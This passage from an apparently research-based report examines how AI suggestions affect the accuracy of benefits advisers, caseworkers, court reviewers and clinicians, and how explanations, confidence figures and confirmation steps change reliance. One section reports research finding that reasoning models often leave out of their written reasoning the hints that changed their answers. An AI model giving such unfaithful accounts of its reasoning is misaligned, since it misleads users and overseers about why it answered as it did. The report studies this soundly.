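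In an invented example, a charity's advisers working alone are right half the time, both on questions the tool gets right and on those it gets wrong (h_c = h_w = 0.5). With the tool, they are right 85% of the time after a right suggestion (a_c = 0.85) and 20% of the time after a wrong one (a_w = 0.2). If p is the share of suggestions that are right, the gain in accuracy is 0.35p − 0.3(1 − p), or 0.65p − 0.3. The gain is zero when p is about 0.46, so a tool that is wrong half the time would still help slightly. A tool that is right 90% of the time would raise the advisers' accuracy by 28.5 percentage points.

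The experiment by Gosciak and colleagues supplies real figures for everything except p. Each of the 35 questions appeared with a right suggestion for some caseworkers and a wrong one for others, so h_c and h_w are the same:

| Questions | Alone | After a right suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
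| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

A tool has to be right more than four times out of five to help caseworkers with easy questions, but almost any tool would help with hard ones, because caseworkers' own accuracy on those is so low. A chatbot that is 76% accurate would raise caseworkers' accuracy by about 22 points across all 35 questions, but if it were no more accurate on the easy ones, it would lower their accuracy on those by about 3 points. It probably would be more accurate on easy questions, since the researchers ended up with few wrong suggestions for them. But a charity that knows only its chatbot's overall accuracy can't rule out that the chatbot is making its advisers less accurate on the subjects they know best.

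Results on the same 35 questions also show whether a person's review improves on the tool's answers. Caseworkers gave the right answer after 18.5% of the chatbot's wrong suggestions and a wrong answer after 27.1% of its right ones. At those rates, their review would improve on the chatbot's answers only if the chatbot was right less than 41% of the time. Any chatbot that is right more than 36% of the time helps these caseworkers.

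The formula also shows which improvements would help most. If the invented charity's tool is 90% accurate, training advisers until wrong suggestions do them no harm (a_w = 0.5) adds 3 percentage points. Getting them to accept more right suggestions, so that a_c rises from 0.85 to 0.95, adds 9. Gosciak and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own results, calling unused correct suggestions "the much larger problem".

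That is true on average, but a client who would have got the right advice without the tool may now get the wrong advice because of it. The charity might reasonably think this worse than failing to help someone it would have failed anyway.

The figures may also change with time. If advisers find that a tool is nearly always right, they may stop checking it, which would lower a_w. Gosciak and colleagues saw no sign that caseworkers agreed more with better chatbots, but the caseworkers answered 45 questions in one sitting, so the study couldn't test for a change over six months. In the invented example, if a_w fell from 0.2 to zero, a tool with 90% accuracy would still raise advisers' average accuracy by 26.5 points, only slightly less than before. But advisers would catch none of the tool's wrong suggestions, so the clients who received them would have no protection.

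### The chatbot in daily use

Nava's chatbot also went through a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of those with access used it. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time. There were more heavy users at sites that took an active part in training and kept encouraging staff, and at sites where colleagues helped each other.

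Opinions of the chatbot were mixed. Its Net Promoter Score, the percentage of people who would recommend it minus the percentage who were unhappy with it, was 11. Since 40% would recommend it, about 29% must have been unhappy.

Nava PBC lists several reasons caseworkers used the chatbot less or stopped using it. Some needed it only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others wanted details of local shelters and hotlines, which it did not have, or preferred to check official websites. Some worried that its rules were out of date and wanted to see when each answer was last updated. Others felt they already knew what to tell the client.

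The last group may have been right to skip the chatbot. If the experiment's figures are roughly accurate, a chatbot helps little on questions that caseworkers already answer well, and a wrong suggestion can do a lot of damage. Skipping the chatbot would be more worrying on questions that they only thought they could answer. Nothing published about the pilot shows which happened more often.

Chen and colleagues also say that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy "by an average of 40%", which seems to conflict with the experiment's gain of 27 percentage points. The 40% is most likely a relative gain. Averaged over all the chatbots in the experiment, caseworkers' accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points, from 49% to 70.4%. This is a relative gain of 44%, which someone could loosely round to 40%. The 27-point gain applies only to caseworkers who had the most accurate chatbots, and would be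 a relative gain of 56%.

| Comparison with the control group (49%) | Percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| All chatbots | 21 | 44% |
| Chatbots with 96–100% accuracy | 27 | 56% |

The average gain in accuracy was 21 percentage points. Reading the 40% as percentage points would wrongly suggest that caseworkers with the chatbot are right 89% of the time. The 40% comes from the experiment, which tested accuracy using suggestions chosen in advance, without the live chatbot's citations. Readers could easily credit it to the pilot, because *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's short summary of the evaluation, mentions the experiment and the pilot together before giving the figure. The 21-point average also depends on the mix of chatbot accuracy levels that the researchers chose. More than half of the caseworkers who saw suggestions had a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate.

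### Novices and experts

Most research comparing novices with experts comes from medicine. In 2021, Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave 265 doctors chest X-rays along with advice that was sometimes wrong. Some of the doctors were radiologists, and the rest worked in emergency or internal medicine. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate, whether it appeared to come from an AI or from another doctor.

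In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, both the least and the most experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found a more extreme difference. They tested a tool that reads a child's medical notes, underlines passages that match the official criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis. The 21 clinicians, about half of whom had completed their medical training, each reviewed four real cases, two with the tool and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

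| | Still in training | Training completed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 65% (13 of 20) | 68% (15 of 22) |
| Tool's suggestion right | 69% (11 of 16) | 56% (9 of 16) |
| Tool's suggestion wrong | 0% (0 of 4) | 67% (4 of 6) |

The 0% is based on only four decisions. All the wrong suggestions came from two cases, and in one of them the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism, while the tool suggested that the child did not. Only two of the six clinicians who saw this case with the tool got it right, so the other four either missed the sentence or trusted the tool over it. The difference in how the two groups responded to right and wrong suggestions was statistically significant, but with so few decisions it could easily look different in a larger study.

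It is also unclear why the trained clinicians were better at resisting the tool's mistakes. Greater knowledge of autism is an unconvincing explanation, because without the tool they were barely more accurate than the trainees. Leroy and colleagues suggest that trainees lack the experience and confidence to challenge a tool. The confidence ratings, on a scale from 0 to 2, fit that explanation. Trainees' average confidence rose from 0.70 without the tool to 1.15 with it, while their accuracy fell from 65% to 55%. Trained clinicians were confident both without the tool (1.45) and with it (1.50).

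Scepticism can lead to errors too. The trained clinicians were right less often when the tool was right than when they had no tool. This may be chance, but underreliance would produce the same pattern. Across both groups, confidence was about the same whether the suggestion was right or wrong (1.31 and 1.40). Telling staff to "check when you feel unsure" would therefore do little good, because the people the tool misled did not feel unsure.

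Evidence from medicine is only a rough guide to what would help an adviser. A radiologist can form her own view of a mammogram before she considers the suggestion, but an adviser who has never heard of the 30-day rule has nothing to compare the chatbot's answer with. However long he has worked at the charity, he is closer to the trainees than to the experts. Chen and colleagues say that tools like Nava's are particularly useful for newer staff, but the weak link between experience and accuracy in the caseworker experiment suggests that knowing the particular rule matters more than years on the job.

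### Why the court reviewers did better

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, from July 2026, is the most encouraging study of people who are new to a task. A default judgment is a ruling in favour of the side that sued because the other side never responded. Staff at the main court in Los Angeles receive as many as 30,000 requests a year for these judgments in debt cases, and must check that each one meets a list of legal requirements, such as that the company sued within four years of the last payment.

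The researchers built an assistant that checks seven of these requirements. For each one, it recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and quotes the supporting passages, with links to their pages in the case file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly divided them into a group with the assistant and a group without it. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes for each.

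Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes. Their accuracy on the requirements was 5.3 percentage points higher than without it, and they took about 26% less time. On six of the seven requirements they did slightly better than the assistant alone, although the researchers did not show that this was more than chance. In the caseworker experiment, by contrast, all three groups did worse than their chatbot.

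Those accuracy figures can mislead because most requests met most of the requirements. Someone who approved everything without reading it would have been right about 94% of the time, the same as students with the assistant and better than those without it (88%). Whether the students found the real defects matters more. Across all seven requirements, students without the assistant found 67 of 89 defects, and those with it found 75. A rough count from the published percentages suggests that students with the assistant made about 75 fewer errors in total. Only 8 of these were missed defects, so the assistant mostly helped by stopping students from rejecting paperwork that was fine.

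Extra time probably doesn't explain why the students did better than the caseworkers. The reported saving of 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%, implies that students spent about 49 seconds on each requirement without the assistant and 37 seconds with it. Caseworkers who saw suggestions spent a median of 37 seconds on each question. The two 37-second figures are different kinds of average for different tasks, but they don't suggest that the students had much more time for each decision.

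The students could do more with that time than the caseworkers could, though. A student who doubted the date of the last payment could click on a link and see the date highlighted in the file, while a caseworker who doubted a suggestion about travel costs could only search her memory. The students' questions were also easier to check, because finding a particular date in a document is simpler than working out how a rule applies to a client with a disability and two part-time jobs.

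The students also knew more about what they were checking. They had just spent 80 minutes learning the relevant rules from a specialist, and they had printed notes and an on-screen checklist to follow. Caseworkers had to answer questions about everything from student status to child support without any preparation.

The study cannot separate these explanations, because everyone with the assistant had the same training, checklist and citations. Easy checking and prior knowledge probably both mattered. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, which is consistent with this. A charity could copy much of this setup for a narrow task, such as checking that a form has the right documents attached. That would be much harder to do for an adviser who might be asked about any benefit.

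It is also unclear how well the result would apply in a real court. Staff there spend about four minutes on a case, less than half the time the students had. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests that the researchers sampled, although six had defects serious enough to stop the judgment. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which should show whether staff keep checking the assistant once they are used to it.

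### How accurate the tools are now

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is the best public measure of how well current models answer benefits questions. It has 459 SNAP questions from every US state and two territories, and the published scores use 230 of them. The tested model can search the web and ask follow-up questions, which another AI model answers while playing the client. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 74.90%.

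SNAP experts wrote about seven criteria for a good answer to each question, and the score is the share of all the criteria that a model meets. An answer can give the right rule but lose marks for omitting a warning about a deadline. The best model misses 23% of the criteria, which doesn't mean that 23% of its answers are wrong, so the score can't simply replace p in the formula. An AI judge marks the answers. In a check, it agreed with human experts on 80.6% of the criteria, so small differences between models mean little.

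Nava's chatbot gives a figure closer to p. Gosciak and colleagues found that it answered 85% of the experiment's multiple-choice questions correctly, but 76% when they removed the answer options from 89 of the questions. The lower figure is more relevant to an adviser, because clients' questions don't come with four possible answers. In many of the extra errors, the chatbot dwelt on minor details and didn't address the question. It was built on older models, so a version built on a current one might do better.

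A newer model might not do much better, since newer models are not always better at this task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64% on the Vals AI test, below the older Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 66.51%. How people use a model can matter more than which model they choose. In a June 2026 comparison, Vals AI found that models averaged 28.2% when they had to answer straight away without searching the web, which is close to what happens when an adviser types one short question and reads out the first reply. Web search alone raised the average to 32.7%, follow-up questions alone raised it to 52.7%, and the two together raised it to 58.4%.

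The adviser's question about extra shifts also belongs to one of the harder categories, reporting a change in circumstances. Models in the June comparison met an average of 56.0% of the criteria in this category, even with web search and follow-up questions. They also struggled with local office procedures, recent changes to the law and cases where several rules interact. Strong and weak models tended to have trouble at the same stages of a claim, so a better model may make fewer mistakes but still make them about the same kinds of client. For example, the rules on immigrants' eligibility changed recently, and models did worse than average on questions about them.

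## Explaining each suggestion

Even the best models get some benefits questions wrong, so the adviser needs a way to spot a bad answer while the client is still there. The usual proposal is to add explanations, but designers use that word for several different things. Some kinds of explanation make a wrong answer easier to catch, while others mostly make it more convincing.

### Six things called an explanation

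Suppose the chatbot has concluded, wrongly, that temporary earnings do not count. The adviser might see any of these:

| Kind of explanation | What appears on the screen | What the adviser can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the answer | "No. The benefit depends on her usual income, and two months of extra shifts do not change that." | Decide whether it sounds right, which is hard if he does not know the rule |
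| Factors that weighed most | "No", with "temporary" and "two months" highlighted in his question | See which words affected the output, but not whether they matter to the benefits office |
| Confidence figure | "No (85% confident)" | Guess how often answers like this are right, if the figure is accurate |
| Link to the source | "No", with a link to the claimants' guide | Open the guide, find the passage and read it |
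| Evidence without a verdict | "Claimants must report any rise in earnings within 30 days, even if it is temporary." | Apply the rule himself |
| Contrast with the next-best answer | "No, because the rise is temporary. If it were permanent, the answer would be yes." | See that everything depends on whether temporary rises count, and look that up |

Reasons are the easiest kind of explanation to produce. A language model writes them the same way it writes the answer, and it will give a fluent reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

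Lists of factors come from older kinds of AI that predict a number or a category. Methods such as SHAP estimate how far each fact pushed the prediction up or down. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that recommends a change in a patient's medication and lists age as +0.12, blood pressure as −0.08 and kidney function as +0.15. An engineer can use those numbers to test the model, but they do little to help a nurse understand why the change makes sense for this patient.

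One way to get a confidence figure is to run the model on the same question many times and count how often it reaches the same answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checking study from Google DeepMind, ran its model 50 times on each item. If 31 of the 50 runs agreed, the model's confidence was 62%.

To provide links and quotations, the software has to search a set of documents for relevant passages before the model writes anything. Ideally the software then copies the quotation directly from the document, so the model can't misquote it. To provide a contrast, the tool has to identify what would change the answer. Meske and colleagues note that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why they got one answer rather than another.

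Real tools, such as Nava's chatbot and the assistant for reviewing court judgments, mix these kinds of explanation, so it is hard to tell which part helped unless researchers test the parts separately.

### Why reasons can make a wrong answer more convincing

In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the person and the AI more accurate together. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People who built AI tools had hoped that users would notice bad explanations and reject the answers that came with them.

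The same thing happens with language models. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers attributed to a fictional model. The researchers had prepared the answers using real chatbots, so they could control which ones were right, included supporting details or linked to sources. Each participant saw a mixture. The supporting details, which the researchers call explanations, increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

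Kim and colleagues list several possible reasons why people fall for a bad explanation. Reading it closely takes effort, so people judge it by how fluent or expert it sounds. Some also assume that a system that explains itself must be trustworthy. Some errors can't be spotted without knowledge of the subject, and this is the adviser's main problem. "The benefit depends on her usual income" sounds like something a knowledgeable colleague might say, and he can follow the argument without knowing that the rule is different.

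A non-specialist could notice that an explanation contradicts itself without knowing anything about benefits. In the experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and participants relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with no explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest that tools could highlight such inconsistencies. This seems worth doing, but the evidence comes from only three explanations, and highlighting contradictions would not help staff spot a wrong explanation that is consistent.

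When participants saw an explanation or a link, they were also more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. An adviser who feels sure of an answer may therefore not ask about exceptions.

Longer explanations may be even more persuasive. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 online participants to label short news extracts as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Participants chose a label, rated their confidence, then saw a label from GPT-4o and chose again. Half of them saw a one-sentence explanation with the model's label, and the others saw three bullet points, which were about twice as long on average.

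| | One sentence | Three bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 186 | 186 |
| Participant switched label | 14 (8%) | 37 (20%) |
| Switched to the reference label | 5 | 14 |
| Switched away from the reference label | 5 | 14 |
| Switched between two other labels | 4 | 9 |

The reference label was the political leaning that the website AllSides gives the publisher. Participants who saw the longer explanations had about three times the odds of changing their minds, but in both groups exactly as many changes were towards the reference label as away from it. Confidence rose by nearly half a point on a seven-point scale, by the same amount whether or not the model's label matched the reference.

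The study has some weaknesses as evidence about length. Only 51 decisions changed in total. The researchers generated the short and long explanations separately, so the two groups also saw different labels for 8 of the 60 articles, although the result held without those articles. Whether an article leans left is also partly a matter of opinion, so a participant who moved away from the reference label was not necessarily wrong. The 30-day rule is a matter of fact, but the adviser can't see that the chatbot has got it wrong, so a longer and better-organised argument for "no" could easily affect him in the same way.

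### The cost of checking

Explanations sometimes reduce overreliance. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people decide, more or less sensibly, whether checking the AI's answer is worth the effort. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people followed fewer wrong answers. Explanations that took as much effort to read as the maze took to solve did not help. Paying people more for right answers also reduced overreliance.

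The time and effort a user needs to check whether a suggestion is right is its verification cost. The argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let *v* be the minutes it would take the adviser to check, *q* the chance he gives to the suggestion being wrong, *d* the chance that checking would reveal the error, and *L* the minutes of extra work that a wrong answer would cause. He has a reason to check if

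*q* × *d* × *L* > *v*

Suppose a staff member thinks that one answer in ten is wrong, that they would spot 80% of errors if they checked, and that sorting out a mistake takes an hour. Checking an answer is then worth up to 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes of their time. They would read a highlighted passage if it took 30 seconds, but they wouldn't spend ten minutes searching a forty-page manual.

The inequality shows why an explanation can increase or reduce checking. A link to the exact passage makes him check more by lowering *v*, but a persuasive paragraph makes him check less by lowering *q*. If the paragraph convinces him that only one answer in fifty is wrong, checking is worth less than a minute, so even a two-minute search no longer seems worthwhile. An explanation that lowers both *v* and *q* could leave him checking more or less than before.

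The other two quantities, *d* and *L*, also matter. A benefits specialist who reads the passage will probably see that it contradicts the chatbot, but the adviser may misread it, so his *d* is lower and checking is worth less to him, although he needs it more. His *L* is also close to zero if he counts only his own time, because a wrong "no" may not come to light for months, and a different adviser may then have to deal with it. Meanwhile, the client ends up in debt. An explanation can't fix that, but his manager could by giving him time to check and caring whether he does.

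Nobody does this calculation explicitly, but it would help explain why the law students, who could click through to the case file, caught a larger share of wrong suggestions than the caseworkers, who had no link to follow.

Also in 2023, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld drew a stronger conclusion from the research up to then, that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. It is not enough for the explanation to be easy to understand or to describe accurately how the AI reached its answer. They added that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For example, staff cannot check in 30 seconds whether a family is likely to cope with a new repayment plan.

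The adviser's question is more promising because a written rule settles it. But a link alone may not make checking easy enough for him, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rarely clicked on the links a language model gave them. In their own experiment, wrong answers were less persuasive when links were present, so at least some participants must have used the links or become warier because of what they saw. The safest design shows the relevant sentence on the screen, so he can read it without clicking.

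### Showing the evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested what happens when people see the evidence but not the AI's conclusion. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, while people working alone were right 75.1%.

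The researchers then concentrated on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of these, so people did better than the AI. Ten separate groups, with about 72 online participants each, saw different parts of the AI's output or none of it:

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
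| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly lower than without the AI |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing everything helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Only the version with quotations alone helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. The small rise from 61.5% to 64.0% could be due to chance. Overall accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3%.

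The published figures for people without help are slightly inconsistent, since 71.3% and 61.5% would give an overall accuracy of about 67%, not 69.3%. The gain when the AI was right may therefore be somewhat less than eight percentage points. The pattern is still plausible, because an AI can find the right evidence and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. If the chatbot finds the sentence about the 30 days but misreads it, the adviser is better off seeing that sentence than the chatbot's "no".

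The two opposing arguments are a stronger version of the contrast in the table of explanations. They stopped people from following a wrong verdict, but didn't help them when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues mention earlier studies with a similar result, in which contrasts reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. A contrast that only names the deciding fact, as in the adviser's example, takes much less effort to read than two full arguments and might work better.

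This experiment does not rule out letting the adviser's chatbot give answers. Participants could search the web themselves and took about four minutes over each sentence, which is a long time with a client waiting. They were also better than the AI at the 280 sentences, whereas many non-specialist staff are worse than their tool. Correct suggestions greatly improved the caseworkers' answers to hard questions, and some of that gain would probably disappear if they were shown only passages from the rules to apply themselves.

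The benefit also faded with practice. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of participants, the accuracy of people working alone had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Quotations no longer helped on the sentences where the AI was unsure, and showing participants the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. A charity that tests its explanations only on new staff could therefore keep using a feature that makes experienced staff less accurate. But advisers keep getting new questions, so they may never become as practised at any one kind as the fact-checkers did.

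### Showing how confident the model is

Jain and colleagues found that showing a confidence score with the tool's verdict did not work as a warning that the verdict might be wrong. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw it with a score did worse than people without help. The screen labelled even 65% as "low", and none of the 280 sentences had a score above 62%, so people were following wrong verdicts despite a low rating. The harm from showing the verdict alone was not statistically clear, but the two results were close enough that the score may have made no difference.

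Numbers and charts can also confuse people who rarely use them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that forecasts how many nurses a hospital ward will need. Twelve ward managers, who plan shifts regularly, and four nurses used it with and without a shaded band that was wider when the forecast was less certain.

The staff were very good at finding the days when the plan needed changing. They were poor at finding the days when the forecast was most or least certain, because many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band and ignored its width. A short note on how to read the chart did not solve this. When the band appeared, their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7, although they did the planning tasks about as well as before. One staff member asked what they were supposed to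 do with the uncertainty.

An adviser who sees "85% confident" may also not know whether to check the answer, ring someone or just sound less sure when he tells the client. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend replacing the band with something simpler, such as a written warning when uncertainty passes a set level, and tying it to an action. One manager had already worked out their own action, which was to plan for spare staff on the uncertain days. The adviser's version could be "Ask a benefits specialist before you advise on this."

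Other research is more favourable to figures. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study of skin cancer screening in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its uncertainty as a frequency. For the adviser, this would be "about 3 in 20 answers like this are wrong". Meske and colleagues cite another study in which figures for certainty helped people find errors, verbal explanations increased reliance, and the two together increased blind trust. The effect of a figure therefore seems to depend on its form and what else is on the screen, so a charity should not assume that adding one is harmless.

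All of this assumes that the confidence figure is accurate. Jain and colleagues' figure was fairly accurate, but on some of Xu and colleagues' questions the model's confidence was no better than chance. A charity would have to check by marking a few hundred of the chatbot's answers and seeing whether those with 85% confidence are right about 85% of the time. If they are, using the figure to pick out the questions that need a specialist may do more good than showing it to the adviser.

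### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The reason the chatbot gives for an answer may have had nothing to do with how it got there. Kim and colleagues write that language models' explanations usually support the answer but do not necessarily describe the process that produced it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether AI models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In most of these cases, then, the models argued for the answer but left out the hint that had changed it. Both models are now well out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

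The adviser could give a hint without meaning to. If he types "It's only temporary, so she doesn't need to report it, does she?", the chatbot may agree because of how he phrased the question, but give usual income as the reason. He would then think he had independent support for his hunch.

Asking a model for an explanation can also change its answer. GPT-4o gave 8 of Wang and colleagues' 60 articles a different label when they asked for a long explanation instead of a short one. On a larger set of extracts, the model matched the reference label 45% of the time when it gave only a label, 43% with a short explanation and 41% with a long one. These differences are small, and the task has no certain answers, but they are a good reason to measure a chatbot's accuracy with its explanations switched on, in the form staff will see.

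Meske and colleagues distinguish several qualities of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation can make sense to the user, match what it claims to describe, be factually true, agree with professional standards, and help someone make a decision. The line about usual income makes sense but is false. Even if it perfectly described what happened inside the model, it would be no more useful to the adviser, because the client would still end up in debt.

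Meske and colleagues argue that, for a chatbot that looks up guidance, the explanation should match the guidance, not the model's inner workings. The adviser can check that himself if he can see the passage. But an engineer investigating why the chatbot keeps getting temporary earnings wrong needs the real cause, and a tribunal might too, if it wanted to know whether the client's nationality had affected the advice. In both cases, the model's own account is weak evidence of the cause.

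The same test helps decide how far a tool can simplify. According to Meske and colleagues, it may leave out detail as long as what remains is true, but it must not state a reason that the source does not support. Simplifying legal rules takes some care. "Report a rise in earnings within 30 days" is still true without "even if it is temporary", but the omitted words are important for this client.

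### Wording for people who do not know the subject

Even a correct passage is of little use to someone who cannot understand it. The digital agency dxw met this problem when it worked with England's Department for Education on an assistant for staff who put policy into practice. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* describes a central team of experts who write guidance and spend much of their time answering questions from regional generalists. Over three months, the project team built two versions of an assistant that searched the guidance. Experts first judged its answers to old questions, then used it for a fortnight on new ones.

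The team had given the assistant an authoritative voice, with links to specific sections of the documents. This suited the experts, who wanted accurate answers they could trace. It was less useful as a basis for replies that generalists could quickly understand, so a later version used different voices for different parts of an answer. The account comes from the contractor and gives no figures for accuracy or time saved, so it is stronger evidence that the original voice caused a problem than that the later version solved it.

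dxw also found that the assistant could not handle questions that depended on local circumstances, but was very helpful at finding the parts of the national guidance that an expert needed to consider alongside them. The expert then made the judgment. A generalist who got the same passages would have been missing the other half. The agency's advice on where such assistants are useful includes a condition that the adviser does not meet: users need to be able to recognise inaccurate answers.

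Meske and colleagues asked six nursing staff in German home care what they wanted from explanations, and watched them at work. The staff wanted short, concrete explanations that related to the patient in front of them and would "sound like advice from a colleague". They often read only the first sentence of a long text. On busy shifts they wanted just the conclusion, but some had time for more detail on quiet evenings. Some had only recently started working in German and hesitated to ask questions, so plain language and translation mattered a great deal.

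The researchers turned this into designs that show a short explanation first and let the user open more detail. This seems sensible, though they have not tested the designs with users. Giving people what they ask for is also risky, because some of the staff felt more confident after a "short and confident explanation" even when they did not fully understand it. A wrong explanation may be harder to resist when it sounds like a friendly colleague than when it stiffly quotes the rules.

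Rollwagen and colleagues saw something similar when they tested a second feature of the nurse-scheduling tool. The feature suggested six changes to a shift plan, with or without a brief explanation such as "reduction of overstaffing". Most people who used the explanations liked them, and several said they were more willing to act on the advice. Yet participants accepted almost the same number of suggestions with explanations (4.5 out of six) as without them (4.4).

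Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked. With explanations, they spent more of their time looking at the advice (about 24%, up from 19%) and less looking at the shift plan (65%, down from 73%), where they could have checked whether the advice made sense. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people, who then relied on them instead of checking. That is possible, but the study did not measure whether people accepted bad suggestions, and with only 16 participants it could have missed a real effect on their decisions. People may also have needed to look at the plan less because they had already learned from the explanation what was wrong with it.

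"Reduction of overstaffing" is a poor explanation for a manager who wants to check a suggestion. It gives the purpose of the change but not the facts behind it, such as that six nurses are scheduled for a shift that needs four. With those numbers, the manager could look at the plan and see at once whether the suggestion was right.

### What the adviser needs to see

For someone who cannot judge the answer unaided, the most important part of an explanation is something he can compare the answer with. In the adviser's case, this is the sentence that contains the rule, in its original words, with the name and date of the document. Next to it he needs a plain statement of how the rule applies to this client and which fact decides the matter. He might see:

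> She must report the extra pay within 30 days, even though the shifts are temporary. The rule is in the claimants' guide (page 12, updated in March): "Claimants must report any rise in earnings within 30 days, even if it is temporary." This depends on her pay having gone up, not on how long the shifts last. This answer does not cover help with rent or any other benefit she receives.

The first line uses words he can repeat to the client, and the quotation uses the official language that he or a supervisor can check, which is one way to apply dxw's idea of using different voices. The third line serves as a contrast by showing him which fact to ask about and which he can ignore. The last line is there because a quotation can support only what the answer includes.

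A good way to test this format is to put a wrong answer into it. If the top line were "She does not need to report the extra pay", the quotation underneath would contradict it, and he could see that without knowing anything about benefits. In the version with reasons alone, "no" and "usual income" agree, so nothing looks wrong.

Some errors would still get past him. The chatbot might quote a real rule about one-off gifts, which do not have to be reported in this fictional scheme, and apply it to wages. He might notice if the quotation includes the word "gifts", but not if the software has cut that word. The guide might also be out of date. Another rule elsewhere in the guide might make an exception for people in her position, and only someone who knows the rules or has time to read around the passage would find that exception.

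When the search finds no passage that settles the question, the chatbot should show the staff member that it found nothing and name someone to ask, rather than supply its own reasons. The staff member will find this less helpful than an answer and may be tempted to use a general chatbot that always gives one, so the person named has to be easy to reach.

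## Asking for confirmation before saving or sharing

After the adviser has read the chatbot's answer and decided what to do, the draft note for the client's file is still on his screen. With a confirmation step, the chatbot adds nothing to the file until he approves the note.

Asking for confirmation is a good way to catch slips, where someone knows the right thing to do but accidentally does something else. For example, the adviser may still have his previous client's file open, and a screen that shows the name on the file gives him a chance to notice. Confirmation works poorly when the person has a mistaken belief. If the adviser thinks temporary earnings do not count, and the chatbot asks whether to save a note that says so, he will press yes because he believes the note is correct.

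Approving the note also turns it from a machine's draft into his own statement as a member of staff. The software can record who approved which version and when, which could help the charity work out what he told the client if the benefits office asks her for money a year later. But the record is evidence only that he pressed the button, and an investigator could easily take it as evidence that he read the note. Recording how long the note was open wouldn't settle this, because he might have spent that time talking to the client.

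No confirmation step can make staff check the content of a note. A designer can make them scroll to the end or tick a box beside each paragraph, but they can do both without reading it.

### Undo, drafts and locked fields

Designers have other ways to limit the damage from a bad draft, and people often confuse them with confirmation:

| Control | How it works in the adviser's case | Main weakness |
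|---|---|---|
| Confirmation step | The chatbot waits for his approval before it saves the note. | He may approve without reading. |
| Undo | The chatbot saves the note at once, and he can reverse this later. | He has to notice the error himself, perhaps after a colleague has acted on it. |
| Draft state | The note sits in the file with the label "AI draft, not checked" until someone finalises it. | Colleagues may rely on it anyway, and unfinished drafts pile up. |
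| Locked field | The chatbot cannot change the client's bank details at all. | Staff have to type them in, and they make errors too. |

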